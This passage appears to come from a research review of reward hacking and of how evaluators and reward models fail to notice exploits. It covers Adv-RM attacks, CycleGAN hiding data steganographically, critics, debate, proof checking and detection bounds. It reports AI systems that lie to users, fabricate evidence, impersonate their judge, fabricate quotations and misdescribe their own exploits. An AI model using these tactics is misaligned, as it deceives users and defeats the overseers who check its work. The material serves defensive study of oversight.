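Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges by telling them that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When Wu reported the choice correctly but pressed the judge to change it, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. Removing the judges' earlier reasoning from the conversation did not make most of them significantly more likely to accept the false statement, but DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

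In a third experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in part of a reward model's training data. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, the share of pairs that the smaller of two reward models ranked correctly fell by less than one percentage point. With about 16% swapped, the gap between that model's scores for good and bad responses halved. A developer who checked only the ranking accuracy could easily overlook the damage. With half the labels swapped, using the corrupted model to choose the best of up to 64 answers brought no improvement according to a reward model trained on clean labels, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. This is expected, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

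The experiment shows that people may not notice when a record of their own judgement is wrong, so asking them to confirm old labels may catch few errors. It did not involve a policy trained to fool anyone.

### Exploits that someone later discovered

An optimizer sometimes fools its evaluators for a while before someone finds out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes, retells one such case from 2017. CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into photographs that matched the originals. A second network, called a discriminator, classified maps as real or generated.

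A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the photograph can't be rebuilt exactly from an ordinary map. CycleGAN learned to hide the missing details in the map as variations too faint for people to see. The maps looked normal and, at least at first, fooled the discriminator. In one example, the system restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked plain gray.

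This is a working version of the hidden message in the cat picture from *Informed oversight*. The researchers who studied CycleGAN had an advantage over the evaluator in that example because the system contained the part that read the hidden data, and that part's output included details that could not have come from the visible map.

Other cases were easier to find. A program learning to play the video game *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed in its starting town beside animated flowers and water, whose movement kept producing new screens. Its developer worked out the problem by studying the place where the program was stuck.

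Not all 26 anecdotes are about exploits. Some describe superhuman play, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and others describe useful scientific discoveries. An exploit enters a collection like this only after someone has noticed it, found it surprising and told others. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, and their cases show that it takes many forms in many fields. But a list of exploits that people noticed can't show how many nobody noticed. For example, researchers could produce the same list of 20 exploits by catching half of about 40 or 1% of about 2,000.

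### The studies compared

The table applies the three questions to each study, with Wen and colleagues' experiment for comparison.

| Study | Optimized against the evaluator? | Did true quality fail to improve? | Did the evaluator fail to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, answers and programs | Yes, through substitutes for human verdicts | Yes, correctness barely changed | Yes, more often after training |
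| Williams and colleagues, failed bookings | Yes, with simulated users | Yes, the chatbot learned to lie | Yes, because users couldn't see the error |
| Wei and colleagues, Old Bailey trials | Yes, with a simulated juror | Yes, fabrications increased | Yes, because the juror had orders to trust the evidence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, selected replies (2025) | Yes, through a reward model fitted to people's reactions | Yes, if accuracy is the standard | Unclear, since the main outcome was opinion change |
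| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders (2026) | No, the researchers only prompted the models | Not tested, and accuracy varied by model | Mostly, for inaccurate claims |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, the tests accepted some incorrect patches |
| Wu, switched preferences | No | Not applicable | Yes, for 91% of switches |
| Dharna and colleagues, CycleGAN | Yes, with an automatic discriminator | Yes, it hid details instead of learning the intended translation | Yes, until researchers found the hidden data |

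## What a search that finds nothing establishes

Developers often have to interpret a red team's failure to find exploits in a reward model. This result can depend heavily on the search method, as Bukharin and colleagues showed in 2025 when they introduced an attack called Adv-RM. They tested it and two older attacks on the same reward model, using 128 prompts and a strict definition of success. On the test prompts, the older attacks found no exploits, while Adv-RM found one every time.

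### How Adv-RM searches

Adv-RM trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. Separately trained reward models tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar text, so a high score is suspect if a second model scores the same answer much lower.

Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the second one, both rescaled so that their scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $R_1$ scores an answer higher than it scores the average ordinary answer to the same prompt, the adversarial policy earns

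$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y).$$

Any answer below that threshold earns less than every answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters much more than a high score from the first. With equal weights, the policy could learn to give answers that both models score highly. For example, an answer with scores of 6 and 3 would earn 3 points, the same as one with scores of 1 and −2. With $\lambda = 10$, the first earns −24 and the second 21.

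After this training, the method keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and show unusually large disagreement, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Small disagreements indicate little about quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers.

A high score and a large disagreement don't prove that an answer is bad, so in their first experiment the researchers also used a "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters to score answers. The two models in the search had 8 billion parameters each. Both had learned from the gold model's preferences, and they differed only in the order of their training data. A strict success required an above-average score from the target and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

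The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. People and two AI judges compared each attack with an ordinary answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred it but the judge preferred the ordinary answer.

| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
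| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The four human judges compared about 50 pairs for each method, while the AI judges covered 128 prompts and had to rank each pair the same way in both orders. Most of the figures agree fairly well, but the results for attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B differ greatly between judges. If people would have confirmed 83% of the attacks on all 128 prompts, Llama 405B recognized at most 29% of the attacks people would have confirmed. The order rule can't explain most of the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 followed it too and confirmed 71%.

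The attacks were crude. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. A person reading any of these answers can see what is wrong with it.

### Why the attacks stopped working

Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to improve their own reward models. They built about 1,000 new comparisons in which the preferred answer was an ordinary one with an above-average score and the rejected answer was an attack. They added these to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attacks no longer succeeded.

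The simplest explanation is that the new reward model had few exploits of this kind left. But the adversarial policy, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model, could also have been too weak to find the remaining ones. Or it could have found some that DeepSeek-R1, the judge used to measure how the success rate changed between rounds, didn't recognize.

Tests of the Adv-RM search method show that a small change to a search can produce a null result. In the first experiment, Adv-RM had a strict success rate of 93% on the training prompts. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the score threshold. The target reward model was equally exploitable in every case. A team that had left out the threshold would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model was robust.

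Attacks on one reward model also transferred poorly to others. There was some weak transfer involving Skywork but none between the two Nemotron models. A reward model that resists attacks designed for another model may therefore still have many exploits of its own.

### Exploits that both reward models overrate

A more capable adversarial policy would not solve another problem, which comes from the formula. As in the earlier statistical argument, write a reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true quality $V$, the evaluator error $E$ and the reward-model error $M$. If both reward models learned from evaluators with the same weaknesses, they have the same $E$ but different reward-model errors $M_1$ and $M_2$. The adversarial policy's reward is then

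$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = M_1 - \lambda M_2 - (\lambda - 1)(V + E).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, each extra point of evaluator error lowers the adversarial policy's reward by nine points, as does each extra point of true quality. The search therefore moves away from answers that fool the evaluator. A convincing wrong answer that scores 2 on both reward models gets a reward of −18, while gibberish that scores 1 on the first and −3 on the second gets 31. Giving the models equal weight would remove the penalty on evaluator error but wouldn't reward the policy for finding such errors.

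Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly, and they suggest better ways to detect unfamiliar answers. That would help with answers unlike the training data, but less with a fluent wrong answer that closely resembles the good ones. A second reward model trained on experts' verdicts might help more, because experts would make different errors from the first model's evaluators, and the search could then find answers that fool only non-experts.

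Methods that measure disagreement among a larger group of models have the same limitation. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a pair of policies to write comparisons on which the models' scores vary widely. It sets one threshold that 10% of the untrained policies' comparisons exceed and a stricter one that 1% exceed. After training, these shares rise to 33.7% and 11.2%. Training is an effective way to find disagreement, but if every model makes the same mistake, their scores don't vary and the comparison never becomes a candidate.

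A judge makes a final check of the remaining results, so an exploit is counted only if it fools the reward model under attack but neither the second reward model nor the judge.

REFORM, the 2025 method that accepts only answers of unambiguous quality, has a similar limit for a different reason. It doesn't need a second reward model because it tries to establish an answer's quality in advance, for example by generating bad answers with a policy trained on reversed human labels. If people approved of a convincing wrong answer in the original data, that policy learns to avoid it.

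Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures around the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They retrained the reward model with the failures and tested it on answers that another language model had altered in one of four ways: making them wordier, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting harmful words in capitals. The retrained model performed better on average, but slightly worse on the answers with capitals. Its agreement with human labels on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

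These alterations are visible to anyone who reads the answer, so the test measures resistance to obvious tricks. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim more than that, and they say that their search may be unable to generate every kind of failure and that the retrained model isn't universally robust. Their rule explicitly excludes answers of doubtful quality, so readers can easily see the scope of an unsuccessful search. Adv-RM tends to exclude such answers too, but it has no explicit rule, so readers have to work this out from its formula.

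### From no finds to an upper bound

When a team samples outputs at random, a null result can at least provide a number. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 outputs from a policy and the evaluator recognizes no exploit among them. If recognized exploits make up a share $r$ of the policy's outputs, the chance of seeing none is $(1-r)^{3000}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

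The developer can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that recognized exploits make up no more than about 0.1% of the outputs. To bound all exploits, including the unrecognized ones, the developer also needs the detection rate $d$, here the share of the policy's exploits that the evaluator would reject. If exploits make up a share $q$ of all outputs, then $r = qd$, so

$$q \le \frac{0.1\%}{d}.$$

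| Detection rate | Upper bound on all exploits | Exploits per million outputs at that bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

A larger sample can compensate for a low detection rate. An evaluator who catches 5% of exploits would need to review about 60,000 outputs and find no exploits to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the exploit rate. If the detection rate is zero, no sample is large enough, because the evaluator would find nothing even if every output were an exploit.

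The calculation assumes that the 3,000 outputs are independent. If they are ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the policy exploits a given prompt either every time or never, the developer has 300 independent observations and the bound is ten times weaker. The prompts must also resemble those the policy will receive in use. A sample of school-level math problems cannot bound the rate of exploits in medical advice.

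### Why the bound does not cover a stronger policy

The bound applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Further training makes high-reward answers more common, and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the change can be. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are exploits, all other answers earn the same reward, and exploits earn two points more. With $\beta = 0.5$, optimization raises the share of exploits to about 5%. If exploits earn four points more, their share rises to about 75%. A developer could therefore find no exploits in the first sample and then find that most outputs are exploits after training.

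A more capable policy might also write exploits that the sampled policy would never have produced. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes this problem for automatic checkers that review reasoning one step at a time. As the solver improves, its errors get harder for the checker to spot. Both numbers in the bound can then change, because the new policy may produce exploits at a different rate and the evaluator may catch a smaller share of them.

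Developers can respond by sampling again whenever they change the policy, and by using an adversarial search, which is better at finding rare exploits. If an exploit appears once in a million outputs, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of containing it, while an adversarial policy can learn to produce it. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with an ordinary policy they had trained for three times the best number of steps. In their first experiment, the overtrained policy produced a strict success on only 1.3% of test prompts. Many of its answers were still good, with minor faults such as excessive formatting.

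But an unsuccessful adversarial search doesn't support a bound like the one above, because its outputs aren't a random sample from the policy that people will use. It shows that one search, with a particular budget and judge, didn't succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded each attack result with the target model, judge, attacker's access and number of attempts when the source gave them. It didn't treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the judge or the number of attempts was unclear. The same caution should apply to a success rate of zero, which should also be reported with the judge's detection rate.

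### Estimating the detection rate with planted flaws

A developer can measure the detection rate by planting errors in some of a set of outputs known to be correct, mixing the whole set with the outputs under review, and counting how many of the planted errors the evaluator catches. The study of silent defects in AI-written Python code came close to this, and its participants fixed 28 of 71 defects.

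The estimated detection rate is itself uncertain. If an evaluator catches 50 of 100 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the search and the calibration raises the bound on all exploits from 0.2% to about 0.31%. The effect is larger when detection is rare. If the evaluator catches five of 100, its true detection rate could be as low as 1.6%, and the bound rises from 2% to about 7.5%.

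Choosing the wrong flaws can distort the result much more. The detection rate in the formula is an average over the exploits the policy produces, and training changes which ones those are. Suppose the evaluator detects 90% of easy exploits and 10% of hard ones, and the policy produces equal numbers of each. The average detection rate is 50%. If a round of training removes every exploit the evaluator catches, nine in ten of the remaining exploits are hard ones, and the average falls to 18%. After another round it is 11%, even though the evaluator's detection rate for each kind is unchanged. A developer who still uses the original 50% would then report a bound of 0.2% when the correct figure is about 0.9%.

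The human study by Wen and colleagues provides evidence of such a fall in detection. With the general reward model, readers caught 53.3% of wrong answers before training and 29.8% afterward. A developer who measured detection on the initial policy's mistakes and applied that rate to the trained policy would have set the bound too low by a factor of 1.8, and could not have noticed the error from the earlier measurement. Critics dispute how far the result extends to other training runs. Automated detectors can fail in the same way, as did the probe that worked on a deliberately corrupted model but not on the RLHF policy.

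A specialist who plants a deliberately subtle bug may make it harder to catch than anything the policy writes, in which case the bound will be too pessimistic. Evaluators may search more carefully if they know someone has planted errors, so they should have the same instructions and time limits as in ordinary review.

Developers could get a better set of test flaws by training a policy to win the evaluator's approval on tasks with answer keys. They could then measure what fraction of the policy's wrong outputs the evaluator rejects. This rate would be a more cautious starting point than one measured on errors that nobody selected for being convincing. Developers would still have to assume that it carries over to tasks without answer keys, where an evaluator has less to check and may well do worse.

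### What new labels repair

When a search finds exploits, developers can retrain the reward model on new human labels and continue training the policy. There is a good argument that this makes many exploits harmless, because the reward model only has to score correctly the texts that the current policy is likely to write. If developers collect labels often enough, each new exploit appears in the sample, evaluators reject it, and the reward model changes before the policy has learned to use it often. Developers can also return the policy to an earlier version after each correction, so that it doesn't keep behavior learned from the faulty reward.

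Collecting new labels corrects only reward-model error, and it can make matters worse when the evaluators themselves are wrong. Suppose evaluators prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference that best fits these preferences is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of the wrong answer. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the extra labels make the reward model more reliably rank the wrong answer first.

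Training can turn that modest preference into a strong one. If $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

Adv-RM avoids human labels during retraining by treating every attack that passes its filter as the worse answer. It can therefore correct some mistakes that people would have missed, provided the two reward models disagree. But it may also penalize good answers that the second model underrates. People failed to confirm 21% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B. These could include good answers, answers similar in quality to the ones they were paired with, and bad answers that fooled people, and the success rate doesn't show how many there were of each.

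Patching also tends to cover only the kinds of exploit that the search produces. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made the final policy worse. They suspect the reward model overfitted because the examples weren't diverse enough. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* likewise warns that a checker trained on a fixed set of examples often overlooks unfamiliar or less obvious errors, and proposes training the checker against an opponent.

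### What a failed search does support

A failed search is good evidence that crude exploits have become rarer if the same search succeeded before the repair. This matters because crude exploits such as gibberish and repeated prompts make a policy useless, and a developer who removes them can get more from the same human labels.

A search that finds nothing can also mean that training stays stable for longer. With reward models trained on Adv-RM's attacks, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the experiment with the gold model, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly found that policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters drifted less from their starting point when trained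 with its more robust reward models, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

We can learn little about convincing errors from either measure. A policy can adopt a wrong answer without drifting far if that answer was already fairly probable, and an AI judge may also approve of it.

A failed search also shows that an attack has become harder. In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, training one adversarial policy took about 192 hours of computing time on A100 processors. That was enough to find exploits reliably before the repair, but not after two rounds of it. Someone who wanted to attack the new reward model would need more computing time, a more capable policy or a different method. The whole defence process took 672 hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

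The gain in stability may make undetected errors more common if developers use it to train for longer. Crude exploits can act as a warning, because they make the outputs visibly worse and someone stops the run. Without them, a developer can train against the same evaluator for two or three times as many steps, and all of those steps can reinforce errors that the evaluator misses. Bukharin and colleagues measured the longer runs with AI judges and a reward model, so their results can't show whether such errors became more common.

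## Ways to expose exploits that ordinary evaluation misses

An evaluator who has approved a persuasive error may reject it when given new information. An AI-written critique can identify the faulty line of a program, and a proof checker can test every step of an argument too long for a person to follow. Evaluators can also wait to see what happens when someone acts on the output. Developers can examine the model that produced the output by asking it to describe its exploits, reading its reasoning, or inspecting its training data or internal activity.

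A second check helps more if its mistakes are independent of the original evaluator's. Suppose a policy writes 100 wrong outputs and the evaluator accepts 50 of them. If a second check accepts 20 of the 100 and its mistakes are independent of the evaluator's, about 10 wrong outputs will get past both. If the same features fool both, as many as 20 could get through, because the evaluator may have accepted every wrong output that the second check accepts.

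Developers must also decide whether to use the check in training. If they add its verdict to the reward, training favours errors that get past the check, just as it favours errors that get past a human evaluator. If they keep it out of the reward, they can still use it to measure what the evaluator misses. Using the check to choose the best of many training runs also favours errors that get past it, though much less strongly.

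### AI-written critiques

A critic is a model that reads an output and lists possible faults for the evaluator to check. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical example.

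The researchers also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a possible problem, a second rater reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

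The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged half of all answers, the confirmed problems would be 12% of the total. Some raters may also have abandoned a correct verdict after reading a critique. McAleese and colleagues found that critics reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, and that critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also included more false ones.

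People often accept bad advice from an AI. In the 2026 study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing a model's suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and participants adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions were answers rather than critiques, but an evaluator who can't check a critique is in much the same position.

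One response is to have people evaluate critiques of a model's answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on math questions from China's college entrance exam. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 46.1% of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people who critiqued those critiques reached 56.3%. The model was small, so these gains don't show that people could correct a much stronger one.

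*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI critic that reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run programs. Code authors made changes after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests the comments were often useful, but authors can follow mistaken advice, and the figure doesn't account for flaws the critic didn't mention.

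Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They wanted it to make comments with a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, a false alarm costs 10, and checking any comment takes 5. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If checking takes 40 minutes, the chance must be at least 71%. A reviewer that follows this rule will stay silent about many suspected flaws that are hard to confirm, and unrecognized exploits are likely to be among them. A developer who wants to find such exploits should therefore run a more sensitive version of the reviewer on a sample of outputs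 and pay for the extra checking.

The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so their errors may be correlated. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and the gap widened when it had less time to think. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs nobody has found. OpenAI keeps the deployed reviewer separate from the checks it uses in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code writer optimized against a single shared reviewer could learn habits that make later review worse.

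Reviews of scientific papers give some idea of how much critics miss. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a test with 91 author-confirmed errors from 83 published papers. In 2025, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the errors any model reported were on the list. Newer models are probably better. In a study of 82 papers, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, while the top-rated human review scored 48.2%. But fewer of GPT-5.2's individual points were correct, and different AI reviewers repeated each other far more than human reviewers did. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less new information than its separate report might suggest.

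Different AI judges can make the same errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies learned to write adversarial outputs when trained against AI judges that reason before giving a verdict. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses an AI judge. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that an output is good.

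### Debate between models

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It changes the incentives behind the informed oversight problem by rewarding an opponent for pointing out flaws in a policy's work that the policy would lose reward for revealing.

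Experiments with debate up to 2024 had mixed results. Short debates about passages from QuALITY, the reading collection used in the human study of RLHF, didn't improve judges' accuracy. Later debates improved it when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of that gain may have come from debaters supplying missing evidence.

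One experiment tested judges who could see everything they needed. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with its answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected about the same share of correct answers as before. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

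In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers for themselves much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. This is sensible, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Debate will also fail to expose any error that the critic misses, which is likely to happen more often when the critic and the solver are the same model.

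None of these models trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math problems. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played the critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's.

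Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the answers became less accurate. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept about the same reliability for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

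| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Peak accuracy was only two points higher, so the greater benefit is that accuracy didn't collapse afterward. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop.

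Training against the judge still led the critic to develop new exploits. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote very long ones and won on nearly every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic often fabricated quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

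The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment can't show whether debate exposes bad reasoning behind a right answer. Debaters can also point to something definite in math, which they may not be able to do when arguing about a business plan.

Debate between strong models can also help people judge which claims are true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, where a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

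The rise partly reflects a low starting point. If everyone in the debate group had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, and that rise is more than half of the actual improvement. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores has a standard error of nearly eight points. This is encouraging evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't yet show clearly that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one side.

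Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining several people's verdicts after the debate and giving more weight to confident ones. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final verdict did not improve their accuracy.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models, but not when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 (50.9% before, 48.1% after). In the Claude panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct view than to correct a wrong one.

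### Formal proof checking

With a proof assistant such as Lean, evaluators don't have to judge whether an argument is convincing. Someone writes the statement and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules, however well the rest reads. It would immediately reject the false claim about prime numbers that an evaluator accepted after five cases.

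Fluent writing, invented citations and fatigue from long proofs can lead a human reader to make mistakes, but they don't affect the checker. The method's mistakes therefore have little in common with a human reader's.

An AI-written proof without a formal version has no such protection. Readers depend on mathematicians to find any invalid step, who could miss a subtle one even after several readings.

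An experiment could measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written proofs. Mathematicians could review a random sample of proofs that nobody has formalized, and others could then try to formalize the ones that passed. Each false step they found would be an error the reviewers had missed. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a result was false, because formalizing a correct proof can be very difficult.

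Even a checked proof can establish the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so $2 - 3$ equals 0. A theorem that relies on this may be valid in Lean but not be the theorem a mathematician had in mind. Similarly, if the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the output to contain the original items.

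A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but the person can make mistakes. Rewarding a policy for checked proofs is fairly safe if people have written the statements carefully, because the policy can then earn the reward only by producing a valid proof or exploiting a bug in the checker. If the policy also writes the statements, its reward depends on the judgment of whoever approves them. Most essays, plans and pieces of advice can't be stated formally.

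### Judging after the consequences are known

Evaluators can also rate the output again after people have used it. In the simulated booking experiment, for example, ratings collected after check-in would have exposed the chatbot's false claims.

A developer can save each output and its first verdict, follow up after a set period, and count how many approved outputs turned out to be bad. Unlike flaws that a tester plants, these errors come from the policy itself, so the count directly estimates how often the evaluator misses them. Waiting may also weaken the effect of persuasive writing, as it did in the experiments on political opinion.

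There is little measured evidence of how well this works for exploits. The closest result comes from OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted code changes later needed bug fixes, which they take as a sign that the reviewer was catching real defects. They give no numbers, and other changes at the company could have contributed to the drop.

Delayed judgement misses flaws that haven't yet caused any trouble, such as a leap-year program treating 2100 as a leap year. It also misses harm that nobody traces back to the output. When outcomes depend partly on luck, delayed judgement requires many cases. If good advice succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 50%, an evaluator needs about 200 cases of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. By then, the developer may have replaced the policy several times.

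Outcomes can provide an independent check when they come from a separate source, such as an airline's records. They are less independent when the original evaluator reports on a decision they made on the AI's advice, since they may still believe what it told them. Rewarding policies for later outcomes would remove the incentive to make a good first impression, but it would also give them an incentive to influence whatever record the developer uses, as with the AI system that tampers with its own cameras.

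### Asking a red-team model to label its exploits

A red team can also try to find exploits by telling the model to look for unintended ways to earn reward, use any it finds, and mark each use with a label and a short explanation. The team then searches the outputs for the label, checks whether each exploit is real, and fixes the task before training the actual policy with an ordinary prompt.

Evaluators can do this before any training, since a capable model may find many exploits from the prompt alone. Training with the prompt should find more, because reward encourages the model to keep looking. With the labels, the evaluator doesn't have to recognize each exploit unaided. For example, if a model says it invented a citation, the evaluator can check that citation.

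Nobody appears to have carefully measured the method's detection rate. According to an informal account, it worked in one training environment, but that is little evidence of how well it would work in others. It should work best on exploits that need explicit planning, such as changing the tests for a program. A model can flatter its user without writing out that flattery raises its reward, and it can't label a mistake that it doesn't represent as one. A model's account of its behaviour may also be wrong, as it was for the models that described their own coding exploits as a way to prevent reward hacking.

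The labels don't depend on what the evaluator can perceive, but deciding whether a labelled exploit is real usually does. If developers reward the model for labels that the evaluator confirms, they train it to report exploits that the evaluator can already understand. It is better to treat unconfirmed labels as leads for a specialist and to keep the labels out of the actual policy's reward. Once a red team knows about an exploit, it still has to fix the reward, which is hard if the raters prefer flattery.

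### Measuring how little reasoning a reward required

An exploit is often easier than the intended task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues use this difference to detect models that write out plausible reasoning while taking their answer from somewhere else. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward of the answers at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward plotted against the share of the reasoning completed.

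Suppose an honest solver has average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.30 under the curve. A model that read the answer in the prompt might have rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.975. TRACE classifies a response as an exploit if its area is larger than the model's average before training.

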